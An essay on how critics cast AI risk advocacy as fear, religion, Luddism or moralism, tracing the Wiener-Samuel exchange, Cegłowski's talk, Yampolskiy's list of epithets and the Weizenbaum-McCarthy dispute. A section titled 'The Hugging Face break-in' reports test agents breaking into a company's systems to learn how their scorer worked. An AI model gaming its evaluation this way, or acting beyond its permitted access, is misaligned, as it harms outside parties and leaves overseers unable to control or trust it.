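# How critics of AI risk advocacy cast it as religion, fanaticism and careerism, and what that did to safety work

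## What the advocates argued and what their critics called them

AI risk advocacy is the practice of arguing, in public or in research, that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe and that work to prevent it should start now. It goes back at least to 1960. Some critics have disputed the argument, for instance by maintaining that such machines are impossible or centuries away. Others, often the same people, have described the advocates as frightened, preachy, lost in science fiction, religious, fanatical or after money. These descriptions can have effects of their own, because an editor or funder with no time to examine an argument may judge it by its advocates' reputation.

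### Terms

AI safety is research on making AI systems do what their designers intend and avoid serious harm. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy uses "AI risk" to cover both present harms, such as discrimination, automated crime and loss of privacy, and the longer-term danger from machines more capable than people. The advocates discussed here care mainly about the longer-term danger.

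Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches humans across most intellectual tasks; a superintelligence would far exceed human abilities. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The intelligence explosion is the hypothesis that machines able to improve their own design would quickly far surpass humans. The Singularity is the predicted point at which superhuman machine intelligence makes the future impossible to foresee. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) called it a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". His term covered more than the intelligence explosion, because he thought computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the human brain might also bring the Singularity about.

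### The argument and the people who made it

The advocates argued that no known law of physics caps intelligence at the human level, so machines may one day exceed it. They reasoned that a machine as good as its builders at designing machines could improve its own design, and because electronic hardware runs far faster than brains, it might move quickly from human level to far beyond it. They also argued that high intelligence does not guarantee humane goals, so a very capable system might pursue an aim that its designers specified badly. Whatever the aim, more resources and freedom from interference would help the system achieve it, so people who noticed the mistake might no longer be able to correct it. They concluded that safety work has to begin first, since making such a system safe will probably take longer than making it powerful.

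The claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently is called the orthogonality thesis. Its stock illustration is a machine built to run a paper clip factory that becomes superintelligent and turns everything, including people, into paper clips. Much of the dispute over the argument is about this claim and the claim about speed.

Six people did most to develop the argument:

- Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines may act too fast for human correction to arrive in time.
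- I. J. Good, a British statistician, introduced the "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and said that the first such machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.
- Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, told a symposium sponsored by the American space agency NASA in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years, and named human extinction as one possible result.
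- Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started from Good's paragraph and tried to work out how fast a machine would grow if it kept reinvesting its intelligence in its own improvement.
- Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the argument its best-known book-length form in *Superintelligence* (2014).
- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the case from inside mainstream AI research, most fully in *Human Compatible* (2019).

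The advocates were less united than the labels suggest, and a description that fits one may not fit another. Good opened his paper by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he was hoping for the intelligence explosion he named. Vinge thought that competition between states and companies made the Singularity unavoidable if it was possible at all. Wiener was writing about machines that already existed, including a program that had learned to beat its own programmer at checkers.

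### Machine ethics

Machine ethics is a separate undertaking, though critics and journalists can easily run the two together. It is the research field that tries to build machines able to follow or reason about ethical principles. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, defined its concern as the behaviour of machines toward their users, and perhaps toward other machines. The work is constructive and often small in scale. One of their illustrations turns a simple form of utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one with the best consequences, into arithmetic:

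Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

The program multiplies the strength of each affected person's pleasure or displeasure (on a scale from 2 to −2, say) by how long it would last and how likely it is. It adds up the results for each available action and picks the one with the highest total. The Andersons thought the theory behind it inadequate because it can justify sacrificing one person to benefit the rest. They preferred a set of duties that can override one another, and reported that, in a limited domain, a machine could derive an ethical principle from examples of correct judgments and then act on it.

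People can work on machine ethics without any opinion about AGI, and people who warn of catastrophe may have no faith in machine ethics as a remedy. The clearest example is Vinge, who argued that any rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous version. Both groups did worry that machines might not behave ethically. The Andersons suggested that people fear autonomous machines because of this doubt, and they offered machine ethics as a more realistic answer than giving up the technology.

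### Objections and characterisations

An objection is a reason to think a claim false or unsupported, while a characterisation describes the motives or temperament of the people who make the claim, or the sort of group they belong to. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski used both, and labelled them openly, in a talk to programmers in Zagreb, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). He set out Bostrom's argument in six premises, then attacked it from what he called the inside, on its merits, and from the outside, by looking at its believers.

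His inside arguments are objections to the substance of the advocates' claims. He pointed out that Stephen Hawking could model his cat's behaviour in his head and still not talk it into a carrier, so a large advantage in intelligence does not guarantee control over a less intelligent creature. He also observed that the successful AI systems of 2016 were fairly simple networks trained on enormous amounts of data, with no component that a machine could keep adjusting to make itself smarter. To answer these objections, regardless of who raised them or why, an advocate has to address intelligence, control or the design of AI systems.

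Cegłowski's outside arguments include a section headed "Religion 2.0". In it, he said that belief in a Singularity lets committed atheists reason their way into the comforts of faith. These believers, he said, imagine building a being with the attributes of God, feel that they must act at once, and need money. Even if this characterisation is accurate in every detail, a machine might still be able to redesign itself.

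Cegłowski had a reason for judging the argument by the people who believed it. He described himself as incredibly persuadable and borrowed an observation from the blogger Scott Alexander, who as a young man had found each crackpot history convincing until he read the next, and concluded that he could not trust his own judgment of such arguments. Cegłowski gave the example of strangers in robes who come to the door with an irrefutable case that a UFO will land in two years. Most people would turn them away without finding the flaw, and would be right to. When listeners cannot judge an argument, facts about who believes it and how they came to believe it are some evidence.

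The strength of that evidence depends on whether the outward signs really go with error, and an example from the opening of the same talk makes this doubtful. In 1945 someone at Los Alamos asked whether the first atomic test could set the atmosphere on fire. The worry would have sounded apocalyptic to an outsider, but Cegłowski called it legitimate, and physicists settled it by calculation. He would presumably answer that the physicists understood the laws of nuclear reactions, whereas he thought AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". If so, the outside view deserves most weight where nobody can test the claim, and less as tests become possible.

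Other critics combined an objection to the advocates' views with a judgment of the advocates themselves in a single sentence. Braga and Logan, in a 2017 journal article that Yampolskiy quotes, wrote that only someone "unable to understand the nature of human intelligence" could imagine a computer with more imagination, wisdom or intuition than a person. Their objection is about what intelligence consists of, but they phrased it as a remark on the competence of anyone who disagrees. They added that they intended no insult.

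### Yampolskiy's list

Yampolskiy's survey of scepticism about AI risk contains the fullest collection of such remarks, in a single paragraph. He reports that critics have dismissed the concern as "crypto-religious", "pseudoscientific", "alarmism", "luddite", "magical thinking", "technopanic", "Terminator-like fantasies" and "mental masturbation". They have attributed it to a "Frankenstein complex", and have called the people who hold it "fearmongers", "AI Apocalypsarians", "megalomaniacal", "crazy" and believers in a "nerd Apocalypse".

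Yampolskiy is himself an advocate who works on AI safety, and he states in his acknowledgements that he would benefit if the field flourished. He collected the epithets to show how badly critics had behaved and did not try to measure how common they were. His paragraph cites thirteen sources: a Wikipedia article, several blog posts, two publications of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (a think tank in Washington), a comment on the online magazine *Edge*, Cegłowski's talk, and four pieces from journals, a yearbook and an academic symposium. "Crypto-religious" comes from the Wikipedia article, so the list does not identify who used it. One of the journal papers is titled *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, an unlikely thesis for a sceptic.

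Nine of the epithets, from "crazy" to "phantasmagorical AI", come from one talk by Cegłowski. "Alarmism" comes from a 2016 post on the group blog Boing Boing that reproduces part of that talk, so two of the thirteen sources have the same origin. In June 2026 the blog recommended the talk again in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?*, which repeated the phrases "Religion 2.0" and "nerd Apocalypse".

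Some of the nine also mean something different in context. Cegłowski compared everyone's understanding of the mind, his own included, to chemistry in the seventeenth century. He praised the alchemists as careful experimenters and did not call safety researchers alchemists. He applied "quasi-sociopathic" to a checklist of the six skills that Bostrom thought a machine would need to take over the world, and he accused AI believers in Silicon Valley of cultivating those skills in themselves. His chief example was Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator. He did aim "deplorable beliefs" and "AI weenie" at people who take AI risk seriously.

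Six of the thirteen sources on the list are from 2016, two years after Bostrom's book, and the oldest is from 2001. The list is good evidence that name-calling was widespread once the argument had reached a large public, but it offers little evidence about the decades before that.

Advocates also labelled their critics. Yampolskiy says he first used "AI risk denier" in 2015, and he models the term on climate change denial. In the 2021 survey he applies "denial" to people who reject even the risks of existing systems. He calls doubts about superintelligence scepticism, because the evidence there is weaker and nobody can yet test such a machine. The distinction is fair, but "denial" still invites comparison with people who reject settled science, and the science of superintelligence is not settled.

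### Six charges

The charges against advocates fall into six groups. Some concern what advocates say, others their conduct or motives, and each group would need different evidence.

| Charge | What critics allege | Concerns | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrational fear | The warning comes from a dread of machines ("Frankenstein complex") | Motive | Advocates raise the same alarm about every new machine, name no mechanism of harm, and keep the fear after the danger fails to appear |
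| Moralism | Advocates condemn colleagues instead of showing that their work does harm | Conduct | Writings that pass judgment on researchers without an argument about effects |
| Science fiction | The scenario comes from stories ("Terminator-like fantasies") | Content | Steps in the argument that have no support outside fiction |
| Religion | The belief has the form of a faith and meets the same needs ("crypto-religious") | Content and motive | Close parallels with religious doctrine, and believers who hold on when predictions fail or reasons run out |
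| Fanaticism | The cause overrides ordinary judgment and decency ("megalomaniacal") | Conduct | Documented coercion, violence or punishment of dissent |
| Careerism | Alarm brings money, posts and fame ("opportunism") | Motive | Warnings that follow the funding, or private views at odds with public ones |

Yampolskiy's list does not include moralism. Critics accused the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum of it in the 1970s, well before the period Yampolskiy's sources cover.

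Calling the risk argument science fiction can lead to a real objection. If some step of the argument has no support outside novels and films, the argument fails at that step, and a critic can say so without mentioning novels. Some advocates did have ties to science fiction, but those ties don't show that any premise is wrong. Vinge wrote science fiction, and Good advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, an essay from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

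Charges about a group's conduct can be wholly true without weakening its argument, since a group that bullies its members may still be right about AI. But evidence of bullying is a good reason not to join or fund the group, so the charge can still do practical damage.

An advocate's motives matter most when the public has to take their word for something, such as a personal estimate of the probability of extinction that nobody else can check. They matter much less when the premises are in print for anyone to examine. Motives are also hard to establish from outside, and either side can question the other's. Yampolskiy has questioned those of AI researchers whose salaries depend on unhindered development. At the start of *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) promised to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but some pages later they conceded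 that they could not in good faith say whether any sceptic's argument had an ulterior motive.

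## Magic, Frankenstein and Luddism as charges of irrational fear

The charge of irrational fear dates from the start of the modern debate. In May 1960 *Science* published Norbert Wiener's warning about machines that learn. In September it published a reply by Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written a checkers program of the kind Wiener based much of his case on. Samuel argued that a machine has no intentions beyond those its programmer gives it, and that anyone who thinks otherwise either believes in magic or denies that people have a will. Later critics spoke of Frankenstein's monster, or of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed textile machines in the early nineteenth century. Like Samuel, they suspected that the alarm comes from a fault in the person who raises it.

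### Wiener's warning

Wiener rejected what he described as a common belief that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it, and that its makers can therefore always step in and change what it does. His evidence was the way game-playing programs learn. A simple program gives a fixed numerical weight to each feature of a position, such as the pieces won or lost and their freedom to move, and plays the legal move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews past games, works out which weights would have corresponded best to the wins, and plays on with the new weights. Its programmer writes the learning procedure but does not choose the resulting weights. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of play, such a program could beat its programmer at checkers, though it stayed clumsy in the endgame because it applied the same strategy at every stage.

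Wiener allowed that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he worried that the operator of a fast machine may find out what it was doing only after it has finished. He compared this operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot feel where his limbs are. An off switch does not help an operator who learns too late that he should use it. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and is close to drowning when his master returns.

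Speed would matter less if machines always pursued what people wanted, but Wiener gave reasons to doubt that they would. He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped it. His more serious example was a machine trained for nuclear war. It could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would wipe out humanity, so its builders would have to train it on a war game with written rules for victory. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the country.

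Wiener had held this view for at least a decade. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past alarms over technology, quotes an article he drafted for the *New York Times* in 1949, in which he predicted that machines would do "what we ask them to do and not what we ought to ask them".

### Samuel's reply

"A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," Samuel wrote in reply to Wiener, in a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints with some cuts. Wiener's article mentions the genie in the *Arabian Nights* and W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener chose these stories because the magic in them carries out wishes literally. He expected similar disasters in the real world wherever people work toward a common purpose with a very different kind of agent and describe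 that purpose incompletely. His claim doesn't depend on anything supernatural, so Samuel was answering only the illustration.

Samuel's next premise, that a machine does not possess a will, is stronger. Wiener had compared intelligent machines to a clever Greek slave who comes to dominate his duller Roman master, and had concluded that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. But a slave has wants of his own before he is enslaved, and Samuel could fairly ask where a machine's wants would come from. Later advocates of work on AI risk accept part of this, since their orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals. The premise does not answer the war game example, however, because there the machine pursues exactly the victory that its builders defined.

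Samuel also insisted that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. This may mean that the program and the data together determine everything a machine does, which is true of an ordinary computer and which Wiener had no need to deny. Or it may mean that the programmer foresees and intends everything the machine does, but Samuel's own checkers program is evidence against that. He partly conceded the difference when he wrote that a machine's apparent intentions are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules that the programmer specified. Wiener feared what a machine might derive from a badly written rule.

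Four years later, in Burck's (1964) *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Samuel said that his program beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. This explanation is reasonable, and it supports Wiener's point about delay, since nobody can check several years of analysis before the next move.

Samuel also predicted programs that would modify their own rules and machines that would design more powerful machines. He thought people would stay on top because they would first have to work out how to show the machines these things, which would deepen their own understanding. He admitted one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of its makers, but thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck estimated that copying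 the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, even at five cents a cell and one cent a connection. On the article's own figures of 10 billion cells with at most 10,000 connections each, the cost would be roughly $1 trillion, a million times less.

Samuel wrote that anyone who expected a machine to develop a will must believe either in magic or that human actions are as mechanical as a machine's. He clearly expected readers to find the mechanical view absurd, yet some of his colleagues held it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, pioneers of AI at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, argued in Burck's article that a person is no more and no less determinate than a computer. The psychologist Pinker, a leading modern critic of AI alarm, takes the same view. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he explains purpose as the control of physical operations that reduce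 the gap between a current state and a goal, and credits Wiener with the idea. On this view, a machine can have goals without magic, and the dispute is about which goals it will have.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyberattack tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not learn until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

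Samuel could reply that people had trained the agents and set the test, so the result still came in some sense from what people put in. But his premise is reassuring only if it means that the makers foresee and intend what the machine does, and this case contradicts that. It closely fits Wiener's description, since the agents pursued a score instead of the intended purpose and the operator learned of the damage a week late. One break-in by agents already working on hacking tasks is weak evidence about catastrophe, but it shows that the mechanism Wiener described was not superstition.

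### "Obsession"

Samuel did not change his mind about Wiener. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In March 1981, seventeen years after Wiener's death, he sent P. R. Masani, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh, his revised comments on "The Future of Automatic Machinery", a paper Wiener wrote in the early 1950s. Samuel's computer file for the letter (Samuel, 1981) contains several drafts. In some he wrote of Wiener's "later obsession" with the dangers of automation, and in others of an "almost paranoid obsession". It is unclear which wording Masani received. In one draft, Samuel accused those who shared Wiener's outlook of doing science and civilisation a disservice by blaming the computer for human failings.

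Samuel praised the earlier paper as level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 article. He thought it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were largely unjustified. Samuel had some reason to say this, since by 1981 computers had brought large benefits and no catastrophe. But his comments also show that Wiener underestimated what machines could do. In the early 1950s Wiener doubted that computers would soon translate languages or take over the work of file clerks, and Samuel observed that they had far exceeded those expectations in handling information. Someone with an irrational fear of machines would more likely have overestimated them.

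In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview U.S. News & World Report published in February 1964, Wiener said the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness", not the computer itself. He called robots taking over the earth science fiction, unless people got into the habit of leaving everything to the machine. He said machines certainly would not learn more than people for a long time, if ever. He was alarmed by the idea of programming a computer to decide on nuclear war, when nobody had any experience from which to judge the program. He wanted systems that would tell commanders what would happen if they pressed the button, and when they should not press it.

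His concern about speed was respectable by then. Burck described a recent article in *Science* that raised the worry that military computers would react too fast for the people nominally in charge. He thought the warnings were one-sided and based on supposition, but wrote that only fools would ignore them. He also reported that military and computer experts were already studying the problem.

### The Frankenstein complex

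The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave this supposed dread its most lasting name, the "Frankenstein complex". He used it for the fear of mechanical men, the expectation that a creature will turn on its creator. In his fiction, the fear is strongest toward robots that look most human. He said that he had written his robot stories from 1939 on to combat it. His robots follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people, require it to obey them, and let it protect itself only so far as the other two laws allow.

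Asimov argued against the fear of robots as an engineer would. Knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and pressure cookers have safety valves, and he asked readers to consider a robot as another artifact, no more sacrilegious than the rest. This rebuts the idea that building a robot is a sin that brings its own punishment. But the argument depends on someone designing the robot's safeguards, which is what AI safety researchers say they are trying to do.

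In 2007 the computer scientist Lee McCauley applied Asimov's term "Frankenstein complex" to public debate. He called public fear the biggest hurdle for intelligent robots and traced it to a sense that some technologies intrude on God's domain. Several people, he wrote, had made a name for themselves partly by stirring up that fear. He argued that a robot rebellion was not a serious prospect. He also asked robotics researchers about Asimov's Three Laws, in what he admitted was an unscientific survey, and concluded from their answers that the laws were impractical. He suggested safety constraints and a professional standard like the Hippocratic oath instead. McCauley therefore agreed with the advocates that intelligent robots need safeguards and that the Three Laws do not work, but he disagreed with them about how likely a rebellion is and how people ought to talk about it.

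Bryson and Kime's *Just Another Artifact* attributes exaggerated fear of AI, even among computer scientists, to confusion about what it is to be human. It describes a 1995 workshop at Tufts University where participants, including the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the roboticist Hans Moravec, discussed a future in which machines make all the critical decisions and inevitably conclude that humanity is not worth supporting. Such confusion is a plausible explanation for one step in the workshop's story, which assumes that machines would develop a human sort of contempt without explaining how. It does not account for the bottle factory scenario, which doesn't depend on the program having any attitude toward people.

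By 2015 the comparison to Frankenstein was familiar enough that writers raised it in order to qualify it. *Should We Fear Our Machine Overlords?*, published by Law & Liberty, acknowledges that the worries of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk could be dismissed as the latest form of a Romantic fear that began with Frankenstein's monster, but answers that both are serious people who deserve attention. In *Fear Not The AI*, the physicist and novelist Benford (2015) called Frankenstein a misleading icon, but added that "we can trust the nay-sayers to keep it that way". He compared their worry to the fear of car and aeroplane crashes, which he considered a useful check on design.

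The editorial introduction to Pinker's essay uses the comparison to argue from past mistakes. It lists Pandora, the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein, the population bomb and the Y2K bug (a date fault that people expected to crash computers in 2000) as disaster scenarios that found a worried audience. A long run of false alarms is a fair reason to be less confident in the next one, but this list is weaker evidence than it looks. Several of the entries are stories, which nobody could have tested, and the Y2K bug caused no disaster partly because people worried about it and programmers spent years repairing it.

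Pinker also addresses the substance of the fears. He contends that people who fear a machine takeover confuse intelligence with motivation because evolution happened to combine the two in one primate. Samuel had made a similar point about the will. Pinker also addresses the fear of misstated goals, which Samuel did not, and calls it self-refuting. He says it depends on people being clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and on the machine being able to work out how to rewire brains while making elementary blunders about what people meant.

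Pinker's point about testing holds where tests resemble real use. In Wiener's nuclear example they cannot, because the only realistic test is the war itself. Pinker's point about blunders is hard to reconcile with his own distinction between being smart and wanting something. If the two are different, a machine could understand what its designers meant and still pursue what they wrote down. An advocate can accept everything he says about intelligence and attribute the mistake to the designers' instructions.

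### Turning the diagnosis round

Alan Turing had already identified religious feeling as a source of the view that machines could never think. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he discussed the theological objection that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to people and not to machines. He replied that the objection would limit God's power, and suspected that it was popular because people wished to believe themselves superior to the rest of creation. He also answered the claim that a computer can do only what people know how to order it to do, saying that machines often took him by surprise.

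Burck noted that many researchers disliked the phrase "artificial intelligence" because it upset people who thought it sacrilegious to imitate the brain. In *God and Golem, Inc*, which he finished in 1963, Wiener complained of a taboo against mentioning living beings and machines in the same breath. He wrote that scientists who respected such taboos might earn a reputation as "conservative and sound thinkers" but would add little to knowledge. In the 1964 interview he also criticized a "worship of gadgetry" among people too lazy or cowardly to make their own decisions.

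Each side could describe the other as superstitious. Samuel thought that Wiener saw a genie in the machine, and Wiener thought that people like Samuel's customers were ready to worship it. Both descriptions may fit real people, but neither helps to decide whether a learning machine trained on a war game would adopt a disastrous policy. Deciding that requires looking at the war game itself.

### The Luddite Award

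The comparison with machine-breakers first appeared in arguments about jobs. The Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government* traces the fear of "technological unemployment" to the "benighted workers" of the Industrial Revolution, and objects that the fear keeps returning however often people refute it. The same charge could be made against Wiener, who predicted mass unemployment from automatic factories in 1949 and called the problem "no longer conjectural" in *God and Golem*. A year after that book, Burck expected history to remember the computer for economic growth instead.

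In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who foretell an AI apocalypse. This extended the Luddite label from fears about jobs to fears of catastrophe. The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, singled out Musk and Hawking. He granted that neither was a Luddite, but argued that they had encouraged a wider hostility to technology. In his view, doomsday talk frightens the public and lawmakers and so erodes support for research that would raise productivity and wages.

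Stuart Russell replied in *Human Compatible* that a definition of "Luddite" that includes Turing, Wiener and Bill Gates is odd, since all of them made major contributions to the technology. He compared the charge to calling nuclear engineers Luddites because they want to control the fission reaction. His reply rebuts the label, which Atkinson had already mostly given up, but it doesn't address Atkinson's claim about consequences. A sincere and well-founded warning can still reduce support for useful research, and only evidence about budgets and laws can show whether it did, whatever the warner's attitude to machines.

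The label also fits Wiener badly. He recommended computers for bookkeeping and selling tickets, and told *U.S. News & World Report* that nobody could undo the knowledge of how to build them. He asked for restraint in particular uses, and pointed out that a country that makes a new weapon doesn't have to use it immediately.

### When a fear of machines is irrational

A fear is irrational when there is no mechanism by which the harm could happen. Someone who expects robots to rebel simply because they are robots can't name one, so McCauley's diagnosis fits them. Wiener described step by step how a machine could cause harm, from the written rule for victory to the policy that exploits it, so that a critic could look for the faulty step.

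Fear of machines in general, or of whatever looks alive, is also a sign of irrationality. If Asimov was right that the Frankenstein complex grows with a robot's resemblance to people, those who have it should worry most about androids. Wiener, however, worried about a program that adds up points. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) makes a similar distinction in replying to two sceptics, objecting that nobody is asking whether "a conspiracy of roombas and chatterbots" could take over the world. MIRI was concerned about AGI, and held that one can worry about it without being confident that it is near.

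A reasonable fear should also change with the evidence, and here Wiener's record is mixed. Samuel himself reported that Wiener was calm in the early 1950s and alarmed by 1960. Programs that learned to beat the people who wrote them appeared in between, which suggests he was responding to what he saw. But his warning about literal-minded machines was already in his 1949 draft, before those programs existed. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) traces his unease to another source, the atomic bomb, which led him and other scientists of the period to a critical view of technology. The bomb also gave him a reason for concern, because it showed that scientists could build something able to destroy a country. Pessimists Archive concludes that his prophecies did not come true. That is fair for the factories without workers, at least on the timescale he had in mind. His warning about nuclear command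 applied only if a government handed the decision to a learning machine, and none is known to have done so.

A conditional warning can't be refuted until someone does the thing it warns against, so the person who gives one should say what would weaken it. Wiener could have named a test, such as a long series of learning machines that pursued badly written goals and still stopped short of what their owners would hate. He did not, and he never gave a probability of disaster. Samuel gave one, but had no calculation behind it. Fear out of proportion to the odds is the most common kind of irrational fear, and when neither side can estimate the odds, an outsider cannot tell whether the worried person or the calm one has misjudged them.

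## Moralism and academic politics in the 1976 dispute over Weizenbaum's book

Samuel had answered Wiener by calling his fear superstitious. When Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976, his colleagues in AI accused him of moralism instead, saying he condemned people and their research on grounds too vague to argue with. John McCarthy, who ran the AI laboratory at Stanford, went further in a draft review, linking the book to the "new left", the radical movement of the 1960s, and to quarrels over jobs at MIT. The two men argued about much of this over the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, and dated copies of their messages survive.

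### What Weizenbaum argued

About ten years before the book, Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist's side of a conversation. People treated it as a sympathetic companion. According to *Idle Worship*, a magazine review of the British edition, specialists in psychiatry considered using such programs in place of human therapists. These reactions disturbed Weizenbaum and helped prompt the book.

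In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) pointed to a passage where he had written that he saw no way to put a bound on a computer's intelligence. He claimed that a computer would learn about the world through a different life from a person's, so its intelligence would always be alien in some human affairs. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of the book, describes his distinction between deciding, which is computation that a programmer can write down, and choosing, which depends on judgment. Judgment draws on emotions and other things that are not mathematical, and Weizenbaum concluded that people should never leave important decisions to computers.

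Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, reduced the book to a short argument. As Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, sets it out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to set up situations in which people count as less than "whole persons".
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever part of human experience no language can describe.
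3. It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

The conclusion follows only if a person counts as less than a whole person whenever they deal with something that does not fully understand them. Buchanan complained that Weizenbaum largely left readers to work out what the premises mean and whether they are true.

Weizenbaum objected to machine psychotherapy even if patients seemed to get better. He compared it to prefrontal lobotomy, which "cured" certain disorders but harmed the patient and, he added, the surgeon. Many surgeons, he wrote, spend years seeing patients as objects to cut and sew, and end up seeing everyone that way, including themselves. He feared that therapy by computer would lead patients to see themselves as objects too. This danger comes from what people conclude about themselves when a machine treats them,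 so better engineering would not remove it. It does not require a machine to escape control or, as in Wiener's bottle factory, to pursue a badly stated goal.

Weizenbaum also warns in the book that programs are often so complex that nobody understands the basis for their decisions, and that managers and doctors who use them may stop feeling responsible for the results. Wiener had made a similar complaint in 1964 about people who leave their decisions to machines.

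RAND's *A Computer and Its Man*, another review, describes the book's purpose as showing that computers ought to be kept out of certain activities and that scientists ought not to do certain kinds of research. Weizenbaum wanted scientists to renounce work that attacks life itself, work that substitutes a machine for respect, understanding and love between people, and projects with irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee. His targets included speech recognition research, which he thought its main sponsor, the Defense Department, saw as a long step toward an automated battlefield. *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a set of lecture notes from the University of St Andrews, retells his example of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but did not think moral opposition was enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. Weizenbaum was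 concerned about scientists who offer a technical alternative when they ought to refuse.

### "Indecent"

McCarthy's draft was circulating by 19 March 1976. In it he listed five main points he found in the book: that computers cannot reason as powerfully as humans, that programmers should keep computers away from some tasks, that science has led people to a wrong view of the world, that science is not the sole or even the main source of knowledge, and that certain people and institutions are bad. He also made the remark about the new left and warned "the outside observer" that a struggle over appointments and tenure at MIT had motivated the book.

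Weizenbaum replied on 16 April. He wrote that McCarthy was using "new left" the way people had not long ago used "pinko" and "commie", and that he had thought scholars had given up "argument by irrelevant political association". He called the warning about tenure "bizarre and absurd" and such tactics "simply indecent".

Weizenbaum accepted only one of the five points, the one about tasks unfit for computers, as a main point of his own. He denied that science leads to a wrong view of life, and said that any system of thought gives an impoverished view when people take it for the only legitimate one. On knowledge, he asked how McCarthy knew that his children were biologically his, and whether science had told him. He said there were very few people he would call bad, and gave Hitler and Himmler as examples. He thought some of the researchers McCarthy had listed were often wrong, and sometimes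 irresponsible when they addressed the public. But he thought the Department of "Defense" was on the whole bad and deserved its quotation marks.

### What McCarthy gave up

McCarthy (1976) answered two days later in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*. He admitted that the example about paternity showed he had made a misstatement. He now claimed only that science is the main reliable source of general knowledge, and said he was not satisfied with this version either. He also granted that the book contained statements contrary to some of the views he had attributed to it, but he counted this as a fault, saying that Weizenbaum tended to follow an assertion with a counter-assertion.

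McCarthy countered the claim that a computer's intelligence must remain alien by pointing out that people who are deaf, blind and unable to speak have very different experience from others, yet develop surprisingly similar views of the world. The example shows that understanding can survive a large loss of ordinary experience, and it is the best argument in the exchange against Weizenbaum's second premise. It does not refute the premise, because a deaf and blind child still has a human body and family, and a computer has neither.

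McCarthy gave up less on the politics. He had written that the book owed much "in rhetorical style and political presupposition to the new left". He agreed to omit the sentence unless he could make the point more clearly, and called the point "not central", but a few lines later he refused to drop it. He wanted to defend the Defense Department because he thought the country had suffered from the estrangement of scientists from defence work. As evidence of the book's debt to the new left, he cited a chapter title, "Against the imperialism of instrumental reason", a phrase about imprisoning poor people in inner cities, and a passage connecting "logicality" with American policy in Vietnam. This evidence shows that Weizenbaum shared some of the radicals' language and their opinion of the war, but it has no bearing on whether a computer should act as a therapist.

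McCarthy had a fair answer to the complaint about political association. He said Weizenbaum mostly brought up the Defense Department to discredit ideas by linking them to it.

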